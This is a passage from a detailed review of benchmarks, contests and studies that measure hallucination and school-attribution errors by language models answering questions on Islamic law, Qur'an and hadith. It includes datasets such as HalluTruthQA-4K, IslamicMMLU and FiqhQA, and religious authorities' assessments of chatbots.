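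The larger drawback is that this method excludes some of the most important religious questions. "May residents combine prayers because of rain?" has at least three defensible answers, depending on the school, so the builders would have to drop it or revise it. They could ask instead which of the four schools accepts rain as a reason to combine both pairs of prayers. That question has one answer, the Shafi'i school, and it tests a model's knowledge of the disagreement. But it doesn't test how a model responds when a user simply asks whether combining is allowed. The model might report all the positions, present one as the view of all Muslims, or invent a dissenter.

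Mouhoub's survey lists representing legitimate disagreement, rather than reducing it to a single answer, as one of the basic requirements for Islamic question answering. HalluTruthQA-4K can't show whether a model meets this requirement, because its builders revised or dropped the questions that would test it. They don't say how many, so it is also hard to tell how much of Islamic law the remaining questions represent.

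### The HalluScoring contest

A shared task in 2026 also used HalluTruthQA-4K as test material for part of the contest (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*). Thirteen teams entered, six of them in the track on Islamic knowledge. Each system in this track read a question and Fanar's answer, decided whether the answer contained a hallucination, and then chose the correct answer from the six options.

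The rules limited models to 13 billion parameters and banned searching during the test, so a system had to rely on what it had learned in training. The organisers kept the test questions hidden and ran the teams' programs themselves.

Half of the final score was the macro-F1 for detection, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The other half was the share of questions on which the system both labeled Fanar's answer correctly and chose the correct option.

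The organisers scored every system twice on how it judged Fanar's answer, once without giving it the options (the blind setting) and once after giving it the options (the assisted setting).

| Islamic knowledge track | Assisted | Blind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anhnamxtanh | 88.2 | 85.9 |
| Hashtag AI | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| DzairVerse | 78.8 | 75.8 |
| IslamicAI | 73.1 | 65.4 |
| HelsinkiTeam | 72.0 | 66.6 |
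| ShadowDz | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| Baseline (Fanar judging its own answers) | 66.2 | 62.8 |

Seeing the options raised the teams' average by about 4.4 points, though Hashtag AI did slightly worse with them. The blind scores are a better guide to practical use, because a real user's question doesn't come with six possible answers, one of them guaranteed to be right. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the Islamic test set had only 200 questions according to Alansari and colleagues, or 400 according to Bekhouche and colleagues.

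The winning team, Anhnamxtanh, had its model choose both the true option and the option that best matched Fanar's answer. If the two choices were the same, the system accepted the answer, and if they differed, it called the answer a hallucination. This is very close to how a human marker uses an answer key.

The method should work well when the options differ on the point the answer got wrong. In the question about prostration, for instance, one distractor repeats Fanar's mistaken verse 29. The method should work less well when the mistake is in a supporting detail that none of the options mentions, because the correct option could still be the best match for the answer. It would then miss false evidence given for a correct conclusion.

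Another part of the contest shows that detectors can do much worse when the questions change. It tested them on HalluScore, a separate dataset of questions chosen because they tend to make models hallucinate, including some on religion. The score is roughly the percentage chance that a detector rates a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a sound one, so guessing would score 50. The best team, REGLAT, scored 94.13 on its practice data, which mixed HalluScore with HalluTruthQA, but only 77.17 on the HalluScore test.

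HalluScore also uses a slightly different definition of hallucination. If a wrong answer includes a statement of uncertainty, the annotators count it as an error and not as a hallucination. The distinction matters for religious questions because a warning that the answer might be wrong gives the user a reason to ask a scholar.

### A detector that learned from wrong options

Khaled Ziani, an independent researcher in Paris, built a system for the Islamic track by training Gemma 4, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.928 for detection. The system labeled 93.5% of 600 answers correctly and chose the right option for 89.5% of the questions. Its combined score is 0.912, higher than the contest winner's 0.882.

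The two scores aren't comparable. Ziani gave credit for a correct option even when the system had misjudged Fanar's answer, whereas the organisers required both the option and the judgement to be correct. The official results don't list his name or his score. In his own comparison table, Fanar scores 0.894 for judging its own answers, but the same model scored 66.2 at best as the contest's baseline, so the prompts, questions and scoring evidently made a large difference.

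A more serious doubt is that the system may have been trained on the 600 test questions. Ziani's training data also includes 600 questions from HalluTruthQA, and he does not describe how he kept the two sets apart. If they are the same questions, the system had already seen the answers, and its score would partly measure memory.

How Ziani labelled his training data bears more directly on what should count as an error. To teach the model to detect hallucinations, he assembled 43,400 question-answer pairs. Half came from the contest described in *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with multiple-choice questions about Islamic inheritance and other subjects. Ziani paired about half of these questions with the correct option and labelled those pairs "Non-Hallucinated". He paired each of the rest with a wrong option and labelled those pairs "Hallucinated".

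For example, in one inheritance question, a man leaves 12,000 dirhams, a wife, two daughters and a full brother. The correct option gives the wife 1,500, the daughters 8,000 and the brother 2,500. A distractor gives the wife 3,000 and the brother 1,000. The question paired with the correct option becomes an example of a sound answer, and the same question paired with the distractor becomes an example of a hallucination.

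This takes little work and yields thousands of difficult examples, because the people who wrote the distractors had already made them easy to confuse with the truth. Ziani changed words in the verses and hadiths quoted in 5,000 IslamQA answers to add a different kind of error. The labels from the multiple-choice questions, however, depend on the assumption that every option other than the chosen one is false.

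### The fasting verse and Shu'ayb's prayer

Ziani reviewed some of his system's mistakes by hand, and two of them show what can go right and wrong when there is one verified answer.

One question asked which verse of the Qur'an establishes the duty to fast. The verified answer was 2:183, which tells believers that fasting is prescribed for them. Fanar gave 2:185, which says that whoever is present in the month of Ramadan should fast it. The expert labelled Fanar's answer a hallucination, but Ziani's system accepted the answer, so the scoring counted this as a mistake by the system.

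Ziani argues that the system's decision was reasonable, and he is surely right. Verse 2:183 states more explicitly that fasting is prescribed, but 2:185 directly commands it during Ramadan. A teacher might prefer one verse to the other, but a student who gave 2:185 would not have invented anything. The question had two defensible answers and still reached the published data, so the builders' filter was imperfect.

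The other case is a prayer in verse 7:89, where a prophet says he and his followers rely on God and asks God to judge between them and their people. Fanar credited the prayer to the prophet Hud, but the speaker in the Qur'an is Shu'ayb. Ziani's system accepted this answer too, perhaps because both prophets warn a people who reject them, and the prayer would suit either story.

Here the system was plainly wrong, and a reader can confirm this by checking who is speaking in the chapter, without consulting any school of law. A quotation checker would have passed the answer because the words of the prayer are accurate, but judging the whole answer can catch the error.

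The two cases count equally in the score because in both, the answer was labeled "hallucinated" and the system classified it differently. A label accuracy of 93.5% on 600 answers implies 39 disagreements in either direction. Ziani does not say how many resemble the fasting question and how many resemble Shu'ayb's prayer. If most were like the fasting question, the system would be better than its score suggests, and training it to agree with every label would make it worse.

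Ziani recommends allowing several correct answers to such questions or making the questions more specific. Allowing several answers is better for the fasting question. A more specific version might be "Which verse contains the words 'fasting is prescribed'?", but that tests recall of a phrase and is no longer about the duty to fast.

He found another fault, unrelated to ambiguous questions. Fanar wrongly named Anas ibn Malik, instead of Abu al-Tufayl, as the last of the Prophet's companions to die. The system correctly rejected this answer but then chose the option that repeated it, so a detector can evidently reject a wrong answer without being able to identify the right one.

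### Could a wrong option be another school's ruling?

If a question is about a point that the schools dispute and doesn't name a school, a distractor could be another school's valid position. Suppose a question asked which prayers residents may combine because of rain. The correct option might be the Maliki position, that only the sunset and night prayers qualify, and one distractor might be the Shafi'i position, that the noon and afternoon prayers do too. Ziani's method could then teach a detector that the Shafi'i ruling is a hallucination. People who write distractors look for answers that a knowledgeable person might choose, and another school's ruling fits that description well.

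This is less likely than it sounds for QIAS 2025, because most of its questions concern inheritance. Bouchekif and colleagues used a language model to produce about 10,400 of these from fatwas on Islamweb and had four experts review them. They made about 11,500 more with an online inheritance calculator. The experts rephrased ambiguous questions until each had a single interpretation. Many of the wrong options are also errors in arithmetic or basic rules. In Sunni law, a widow whose husband left children gets an eighth of the estate, so the option that gave her 3,000 of the 12,000 dirhams was wrong.

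Jurists divide some estates differently, though. Bouchekif and colleagues mention disputed cases involving grandparents and siblings. Sunni and Shi'i schools differ even on the estate of 12,000 dirhams. In Twelver Shi'i law, daughters exclude a brother, so he would get nothing. None of the distractors gives that division, but a detector trained only on the Sunni rules might well reject it.

A question about ritual purity comes closer to the problem. It asks how long a resident may keep wiping over leather socks instead of washing the feet before prayer. The correct option is a day and a night, and the distractors are two days, three days and a week. The best-known Maliki position sets no time limit. Because "no limit" is not among the options, this question would not have trained Ziani's detector to reject the Maliki view, but it would have if the writer had included that view as a distractor.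 Even as written, the question has a single correct answer only if the Maliki position is excluded.

Neither Ziani nor Bouchekif and colleagues report a wrong option that was in fact another school's ruling. The fasting question is the closest documented case, but it concerns a choice between two verses that both require fasting, and the schools agree on that duty. However, these researchers describe no review in which scholars from each school looked for their own rulings among the wrong options. Such a review would be manageable for the questions on subjects other than inheritance, which number fewer than 2,000.

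## Third view: judge a ruling as a report of what a named school holds

An evaluator who names a school in the question is much less likely to mark another school's ruling as an error. For example, jurists disagree about whether Muslims must pray the five daily prayers in congregation or may pray them alone, so "Praying in congregation is only recommended" is true in one school's law and false in another's. But a reader can check the claim "The Maliki school only recommends praying in congregation" in Maliki law books. Even a Hanbali jurist who thinks the Malikis are wrong can confirm that they teach this.

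A checker can mark such reports true or false, even when an answer contains no quotation, without picking one ruling as correct for all Muslims.

Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicTurathBench*, state the rule most explicitly. They wrote 3,465 Arabic questions from 35 works of Islamic scholarship. They require any question on which recognised scholars disagree to name the source, author or school whose answer is expected, a rule they call "pluralism control". One question asks whether a woman may act as agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife, "according to the stronger view in the Shāfiʿī school". It specifies the "stronger" view because jurists within one school can also disagree.

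### Turning a ruling claim into an attribution claim

Ali Abdelaal and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh use the same technique in *IslamicMMLU*. One question asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct option is "communal obligation", a duty on the whole community that is fulfilled once enough people perform it. The wrong options include the positions of two other schools.

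| Option | If the question names no school | If it asks for the Shafi'i position |
|---|---|---|
| Communal obligation | Valid; the Shafi'i position | Correct |
| Recommended | Valid; the Maliki position | Wrong |
| Individual obligation | Valid; the Hanbali position | Wrong |

Naming the school turns a claim about the correct ruling into a claim about what that school holds. A model that chose "individual obligation" would have confused the Shafi'is with the Hanbalis, which is an ordinary factual mistake. The same answer would be right if the user had asked about Hanbali law.

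The rewritten question is also narrower, because a correct answer describes Shafi'i law without settling whether a worshipper should go to the mosque. A worshipper who follows the Shafi'i school can take the answer as guidance, but one who follows no school still has to choose.

A grader can be unfair if it isn't told which school's ruling to expect. *SAHM* (2026), a set of Arabic tests on finance and Islamic law, includes instructions for a language model to grade fatwa answers out of ten by how well they match one reference fatwa in ruling, reasoning and conditions. The model receives the question, the reference, the answer and sometimes a topic, but no separate entry for the school. Unless the question names a school, an answer that correctly gives another school's ruling could lose marks for contradicting the reference.

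### How 26 models did on IslamicMMLU

IslamicMMLU has 10,013 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Of these, 2,013 are about the Qur'an, 4,000 about hadiths and 4,000 about law. The legal questions all come from *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, a reference work of more than 2,200 pages by Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri.

Abdelaal and colleagues had three OpenAI models separately extract rulings from this book, and kept the rulings most of them agreed on. A fourth model compared the results with the text. This produced 2,163 rulings on 797 topics. GPT-5.1, one of the three extracting models, then wrote the questions.

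A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo then reviewed 213 of the questions. The professor approved 207, asked for small changes to three and rejected three. Two of the rejected questions credited a ruling to the wrong school. If the sample is typical, roughly 40 of the 4,000 legal questions contain the error they are meant to test for. That is too few to change the broad ranking of the models, but it could matter to anyone who used the questions to train a model.

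The table gives the scores of six of the 26 models, as percentages. Random guessing would score about 25.

| Model | Overall | Qur'an | Hadith | Law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5 | 89.9 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 90.8 | 72.7 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 81.6 | 94.4 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| Fanar | 66.0 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.8 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 45.2 |

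Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, had the lowest. The ranking also varied by subject, with Fanar doing slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on law but far worse on the Qur'an. A model can therefore do well on scripture and still be unreliable about which school teaches what, and a test of quotations alone would not reveal this.

One recurring mistake was to give one school's ruling when the question named another. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up verses in a fixed text and searches for evidence on legal questions. The paper lists weak attribution of legal claims among the common failures of such systems and leaves wider coverage of the schools to future work.

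The leading models did about equally well on all four schools. GPT-5's scores ranged from 82.2% for Shafi'i questions to 84.4% for Maliki ones. Gemini 3 Flash varied more, from 87.1% for Hanbali questions to 92.2% for Shafi'i ones. The published percentages are consistent with about 180 to 200 questions per school, so even that difference could be due to chance.

### Questions with four valid answers

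Of the 4,000 legal questions, 800 name no school. Each asks for the ruling on a topic and offers four options, one from each Sunni school. All four are valid, so Abdelaal and colleagues left these questions out of the accuracy scores and counted how often each model chose each school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time.

The models had no common preference among the four schools. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. The models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time. More accurate models tended to choose more evenly, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.38), with clear exceptions.

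The statistics for individual models are inconsistent, however. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after correcting for having tested 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a preference too strong to be chance. Its chi-squared, their measure of unevenness, was 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared must be at least 48, and its preference should have passed the same test easily. Either a published figure is wrong or some of the calculations used far fewer than 800 questions.

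Their explanation for the Arabic models is also doubtful. They suggest that the training data came from the Gulf and that Hanafi law predominates there. But the Hanbali school is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and most Hanafis live in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

The answer options themselves can make a model appear to prefer one school. One question asks whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option says the marriage is valid, and the other three say it is invalid or void, for slightly different reasons. A model that chose randomly between "valid" and "invalid" would pick the Hanafi option half the time. A model that favoured the majority ruling would never pick it, and might choose among the other three because of their wording. Neither result would show much about whether the model favours a particular school.

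Models also had to reply with a single letter, so none could give the most useful answer, which is that the schools differ. The questions still test something that matters to users. A Maliki who repeatedly receives Hanbali rulings, with no mention of their source, may change how he worships without knowing that his own school teaches otherwise. All of those rulings could be valid, in which case a checker looking for false statements would not flag them.

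### Asking models to state a school's ruling

AI systems find it easier to choose a ruling from a list than to state one themselves. When Gaben and colleagues tested ten systems on seven fields of Islamic scholarship, the average score was 0.81 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions but 0.57 on open questions without a source to read. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten, scored 0.95 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.80 on the open ones.

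*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested open answers about the four schools. Its dataset, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, alms, and pilgrimage. Each question has a reference answer for every school in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs.

The researchers collected the rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti encyclopaedia of Islamic law, a standard reference that sets out the schools' positions by topic. GPT-4o turned each ruling into a question and answer and translated both into English, and people checked its work. The researchers left out fatwas, because a fatwa depends on the circumstances of the person who asks.

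One question is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, as the Prophet did for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia. According to the reference answers, Abu Hanifa and Malik did not prescribe this prayer for others because they considered it a privilege of the Prophet. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal did prescribe it, and required evidence from anyone who claimed it was his privilege. A model must therefore give different answers when asked for the Maliki position and the Shafi'i position.

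Atif and colleagues put all 960 questions to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Fanar, ALLaM, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Newer models have superseded all six. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and rated it fully correct, partly correct or fully wrong. The table shows the results as percentages, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | English: correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Arabic: correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
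|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 38 | 17 | 28 | 53 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 44 | 16 | 26 | 51 | 23 |
| Fanar | 37 | 38 | 26 | 28 | 48 | 24 |
| ALLaM | 24 | 36 | 40 | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 39 | 38 | 6 | 36 | 58 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 | 46 | 39 | 7 | 47 | 47 |

Every model gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, which surprised the researchers because they had written the questions in Arabic first. For the better models, most of the drop came from answers that were only partly correct in Arabic. GPT-4o's share of fully wrong answers rose by only two points, and Fanar's fell by two. Gemma gave fully wrong answers much more often in Arabic.

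The "partly correct" category includes answers with legal mistakes, incomplete answers, and sometimes correct answers that add relevant information beyond the reference. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that these fuller answers arguably deserve full marks. An answer that gave the Maliki ruling correctly and mentioned that the Shafi'is disagree might therefore score lower than one that gave only the ruling.

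### Did the models know Hanafi law best?

In English, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 56% of the Hanafi questions, 49% of the Hanbali, 41% of the Shafi'i and 37% of the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that more Hanafi material is available online. In their table, Gemini scored 50% on Hanafi questions and 34% on Maliki ones, a gap of 16 points compared with GPT-4o's 19, although they say that Gemini did not have the same disparity. Fanar's scores were more even, at 42% for Shafi'i questions and 35% for each of the other schools.

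The gap nearly disappears in Arabic, where GPT-4o scored between 26% and 30% on each of the four schools. On the Arabic questions in *IslamicMMLU*, it did worst on Hanafi law (75.9%) and best on Hanbali law (83.7%). So any advantage GPT-4o had on Hanafi questions was probably limited to English. This fits the explanation about online material, because some large English-language fatwa sites have many Hanafi contributors.

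The reference answers may also have contributed. The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes or omissions they noticed in several Hanafi entries. Faulty entries for the other schools were more likely to remain and would count against a model that answered correctly.

### When a model says "I don't know"

A model that is unsure what a school teaches can decline to answer rather than attribute a false position to it. Atif and colleagues tested this on a tenth of the questions, or 48 answers per model in each language. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and warned that a mistake would send the model to jail. A stricter version added that the person asking would go to prison and pay a fine.

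Of the three best models in the study, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions when given the stricter warning, Fanar 84% and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-4o still answered 30% of the Arabic questions incorrectly.

The milder warning had much less effect in English. GPT-4o never declined to answer, and got about 45% of the questions wrong. Gemini declined 20% of the questions but still answered 40% wrong, while Fanar declined 25% and answered 48% wrong. After the stricter warning, Fanar declined only 4% of the English questions and answered 54% wrong, so a stricter warning evidently doesn't always make a model more cautious.

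These numbers are rough. The three figures for Gemini in English add up to 105%. With the milder warning in Arabic, Gemini reportedly gave wrong answers 1% of the time, which would be about half an answer out of 48.

Atif and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Fanar were better than GPT-4o at abstaining. They did decline more often than GPT-4o in Arabic, but a model that abstains well also answers the questions it can get right. In the main test, only 23% of Gemini's Arabic answers were fully wrong. If the smaller sample was similar, most of the answers Gemini withheld would have been at least partly correct. A user who gets "I don't know" nine times out of ten is safe from false attributions but will soon turn to another source.

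Asking a model to answer only when it is confident also depends on its confidence being a good guide. Gaben and colleagues asked ten newer models to state their confidence with each open answer, and all ten were on average more confident than their scores justified. On questions without a source to read, GPT-5.1's average confidence exceeded its average score by about 25 percentage points. Its more confident answers tended to be better, so a high confidence threshold could still remove some errors.

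### The same legal term can mean different things

Knowing which school an answer describes is not always enough to judge it, because the schools use some legal terms differently. Atif and colleagues give the example of *wajib*, which usually means "obligatory". Most schools use it as a synonym of *fard*, but Hanafi jurists reserve *fard* for duties established by the most certain evidence.

Hanafis classify reciting the opening chapter of the Qur'an in prayer as wajib. Someone who forgets it can make up for the omission with extra prostrations, and the prayer remains valid. Shafi'is also consider the recitation obligatory, but for them it is a pillar of the prayer, so a prayer without it is invalid. A chatbot could say that both schools consider the recitation wajib, and use the word correctly, without telling a Shafi'i that omitting it invalidates the prayer.

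The FiqhQA grader could not handle such cases reliably. Its instructions contained the reference answer and the model's answer, but neither the question nor the school. If one answer used fard and the other used wajib, the grader had no basis for judging whether the difference mattered. It usually wouldn't matter in a Shafi'i answer, but it could be a mistake in a Hanafi one.

Atif and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for these differences, and say the terms are difficult even for human scholars. They accepted some loss of detail in return for a simpler scoring system. An evaluator could recover much of that detail by telling the grader which school the question concerns, or by asking what follows from an omission. For example, one question in *IslamicMMLU* asks what happens, in the Maliki school, if someone washes for ritual purity without intending to do so. The correct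 answer is that the washing is invalid, which a reader can understand without knowing how Malikis use the word fard.

### Can one encyclopaedia represent a school?

Checking an answer against an encyclopaedia tests whether it agrees with that book's summary of a school. Other books may summarise the school differently, as with the question about congregational prayer. In a commentary on a legal text that makes congregational prayer an individual obligation, the Saudi scholar Abdullah ibn Jibrin reports that the Shafi'is consider it a *sunna*, a recommended practice. IslamicMMLU treats "recommended" as the Maliki position and marks it wrong for the Shafi'is.

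Al-Nawawi records both opinions in *Minhaj al-Talibin*, a standard manual of the Shafi'i school, and prefers communal obligation. The answer in IslamicMMLU is therefore the better summary of the school's position, but a model that chose "recommended" would have named an opinion that some Shafi'i jurists held. The question would be fairer if it asked for the preferred position or named al-Nawawi's book.

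Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on al-Jaziri leaves out minority opinions, regional differences and new reasoning by contemporary jurists. They also leave out Shi'i law, which they plan to add. Atif and colleagues chose the Kuwaiti encyclopaedia because it is well established and presents the differences between the schools clearly. They admit that they had to interpret some ambiguous entries. They have published the dataset and invited specialists to submit corrections.

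Using more books helps, but the test can still be narrow if they all come from one school. Gaben and colleagues drew their legal questions from six works, all by Shafi'i authors, and say that the questions do not cover every school. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, used 38 legal texts from seven schools, though for only 718 test items.

### Letting a model grade the answers

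In FiqhQA, GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference answers, graded the results, and got the highest score. A model may be more likely to grade an answer as equivalent to the reference when it wrote both, which could raise GPT-4o's score even if its answers were no more accurate than its competitors'.

To check for grading errors, Atif and colleagues had two people review a tenth of the answers in each language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually consider 0.8 reliable. In English, the people agreed with each other at 0.82 and with GPT-4o at 0.77. In Arabic, the figures were 0.69 and 0.68. The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Haiku as a grader, but it agreed with people less, especially in Arabic (0.46).

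GPT-4o therefore graded about as consistently as a second person would have. The low figure for Arabic suggests that people found it hard to decide whether two statements of a ruling meant the same thing. But the agreement scores combine all the models' answers, so they can't show whether GPT-4o graded its own answers more generously.

In the abstention tests, Atif and colleagues told the models not to include evidence from the Qur'an or the Prophet's practice. Some reference answers, including those about the funeral prayer, contain such evidence. The grader gave full marks only to answers identical in meaning to the reference, so a model could lose marks for leaving out the evidence as instructed.

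Gaben and colleagues rejected GPT-4o as a grader because it was slightly more lenient towards incomplete answers than the newer GPT-5.2. They used GPT-5.2 together with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was stricter about wording, and averaged the two models' scores. When the scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as they did for 18.4% of the open answers, a third model decided.

The two grader models' scores were very close overall, with an alpha of 0.944, but both models could still make the same mistakes about Islamic law. Before choosing the graders, Gaben and colleagues compared the candidates with the judgement of a specialist in Islamic studies, but on only 20 questions.

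## Fourth view: an attribution that cannot be traced is already a fault

On the fourth view, an attribution that readers can't trace is faulty even if it is true. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Scholars have said that rain is a valid reason to combine prayers." Three of the four Sunni schools do hold this, but the answer doesn't name a school, jurist or book that a reader could check.

The view comes from hadith scholars, who check who handed down a saying before they rely on it. MuslimMatters' *When The Shaykh Never Spoke*, an essay about faked recordings of scholars, applies the same test to legal opinions. According to the essay, Muslims who hear a ruling want to know what the speaker studied, under whom, and in which legal tradition. The same words therefore carry more weight from a recognised jurist than from an anonymous account.

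A chatbot has no teachers, so it can meet this demand only by naming the person or book behind each statement, and a general label is not enough. The essay mentions "Shaykh AI", an openly artificial adviser whose answers reportedly come from the approved teachings of a living Sufi teacher. Its users know whose teaching to expect, but they would need a reference to a particular book or lecture to check whether he taught what they have read.

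### What Egypt's Dar al-Ifta forbids

Dar al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas, has ruled on whether people may rely on ChatGPT and similar applications to interpret the Qur'an. MuslimMatters lists it as ruling 8856, dated 6 January 2026. شبل, in *ما حكم الاعتماد في تفسير القرآن على ChatGPT وتطبيقات Ai؟*, says Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad wrote the ruling.

The ruling forbids relying entirely on these applications to interpret the Qur'an or taking its meanings from them independently. Under it, people should instead consult recognised commentaries or ask qualified scholars. It does not forbid using a chatbot as an aid. In a later restatement reported by Sada El-Balad, Dar al-Ifta said that AI applications may help people find general information but cannot be their main or only reference.

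Some news reports are unclear about this limit. iAfrica first says that the fatwa prohibits using AI to interpret the Qur'an, and gives the narrower wording only in the next paragraph. Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* correctly describes the fatwa as a warning against relying "solely" on AI.

The reasons begin with what an interpreter needs. In the Arabic text that Sada El-Balad reprinted, Dar al-Ifta requires sound belief, sincere intentions and knowledge of eight fields, including Arabic, law, hadith and the circumstances in which verses were revealed. An interpreter must explain a verse first from other verses, then from the Prophet's practice, then from what the companions said, and then from the generation after them. He may use his own reasoning only when none of these explains the verse. Someone who works in this order knows where each explanation came from.

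Dar al-Ifta says that ChatGPT produces its replies from statistical patterns without real understanding, so they may be right or wrong. iAfrica's summary adds that the material behind the replies comes from many sources and methods, some of them contradictory, distorted or the work of unqualified people. No scholar supervises the replies, and their accuracy cannot be verified.

One hadith in the ruling states that whoever speaks about the Qur'an from mere opinion has erred even if he is right. Dar al-Ifta quotes the commentator Ali al-Qari, who explains that such a person has reached the truth only by coincidence and is at fault for guessing about scripture without the necessary training.

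Dar al-Ifta cites the commentaries by volume and page, but for this hadith it names only the compilers (al-Tirmidhi, Abu Dawud and al-Tabarani) and gives no number. A reader can still find the hadith in al-Tirmidhi's collection, along with his remark that some hadith scholars had criticised one of its narrators. A reader who had only "the Prophet said" would be much less likely to learn of that criticism.

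### The Al-Azhar Observatory's test of Meta AI

The Al-Azhar Observatory for Combating Extremism, part of Al-Azhar in Cairo, tested the chatbot Meta AI, and El Watan News reported the results. The Observatory asked for the verses that mention usury, the verses on the rules of prayer, and the ruling on someone who slept and missed the night prayer.

| Material Meta AI offered | Total | Text and reference right | Only the text right | Text distorted or invented |
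|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verses on usury | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Verses on prayer | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Verses on the missed prayer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hadiths on the missed prayer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Of the three false verses on usury, two were clearly distorted and one did not exist, not even as part of another verse. The only verse on prayer with the right text and reference was 8:17, which is about a battle, not prayer. So only two of the 22 verses had the right words, the right reference and a connection to the subject.

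Some distortions changed the law. Verse 5:6 tells believers to wash their hands and arms to the elbows before prayer and their feet to the ankles. Meta AI's version told them to wash their faces and their feet to the knees. Another distortion garbled the words about "fixed hours" in verse 4:103 and left out the command to perform the prayer.

All three hadiths about the missed prayer were invented, although a well-known hadith in Muslim's collection answers the question directly: anyone who forgets a prayer or sleeps through it should perform it when they remember. One of the two verses in the same answer was also irrelevant.

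This is mainly evidence of false quotations, since 16 of the 22 verses had the wrong words. The three verses quoted accurately but with wrong references are more relevant to the concern about tracing. Meta AI quoted the opening of verse 4:103 correctly but cited it as 5:10. A reader who looked up 5:10 would find a different verse and might wrongly conclude that the quotation was invented.

The Observatory was most worried about readers who could not notice such errors. It said that AI tools also credit early Muslims with sayings found in none of the classical books, and cite false references for them. The answers look academic, with headings and precise details under each. Someone who has not memorised the Qur'an may see no reason to doubt them.

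The test consisted of three requests to one product from early 2025, so, like Amer's 30 questions, it gives no reliable error rate for current chatbots.

### Missing references in more recent answers

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, published in July 2026 by Muhammad Sajjad Akbar and colleagues at three Australian universities, reports results for a wider range of chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. Participants in Australia and Britain put questions to whichever chatbots they liked.

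The researchers wrote 50 questions in ten sets of five, including "What breaks wudu?", about the washing before prayer, and "I feel guilty for past sins, what does Islam say?" Their conclusions rest on only 25 of these questions, from the five sets for which they say they received complete responses. But they note that the British answers to one of those sets seem incomplete.

| Fault | How often the researchers saw it |
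|---|---|
| A hadith without its exact book, chapter or number | Common |
| "The Prophet said" or "scholars have said", with no source | Common |
| An opinion credited to unnamed scholars | Common |
| Different scholarly views merged into one | Common |
| "Reported in Sahih al-Bukhari", with no exact reference | Frequent |
| A ruling or recommendation with no evidence | Present |
| A definite answer to a disputed question | Occasional |
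| A possible invented citation | Rare |

Two sample answers from the same chatbot show that these faults differ in seriousness. When asked what the Prophet said about kindness, the chatbot quoted a saying that God is kind and loves kindness in all matters, and credited it to al-Bukhari and Muslim without giving a hadith number. The hadith is genuine, and a reader can find it by searching for its words. When asked about music, the chatbot wrote that some scholars consider most instruments impermissible. That is also true, but the answer named no scholar and included no quotation that a reader could search for.

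On a scale from 1 to 5 for complete citations, Gemini scored 3.8, Claude 3.2 and ChatGPT 3.0, and the other three scored lower. ChatGPT scored highest for fluency, at 4.7, so fluency was a poor guide to good sourcing. However, the participants chose their own chatbots and how to word their questions, and some may have asked for more detail than others.

The finding that missing references are far more common than outright fabrication is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers give no counts and don't define "common" or "frequent". Their example of a disputed question, insurance, comes from the tenth set, but they base their conclusions on five other sets.

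Their last category covers references that looked authentic but lacked the information needed to trace them, so the researchers did not establish how many were invented. Some of the sayings introduced only by "the Prophet said" could also be invented. Because vague attributions can hide fabrications, it is hard to say that vague attributions are common and fabrications are rare.

It is also unclear how far independent experts checked the answers. The acknowledgements thank 15 people for collecting responses, organising the data and independently reviewing the results. Four of them are the paper's own authors, and one is a dentist. The paper doesn't identify any of them as a specialist in hadith or Islamic law, or report how often the reviewers agreed.

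### Is an unsourced truth an error?

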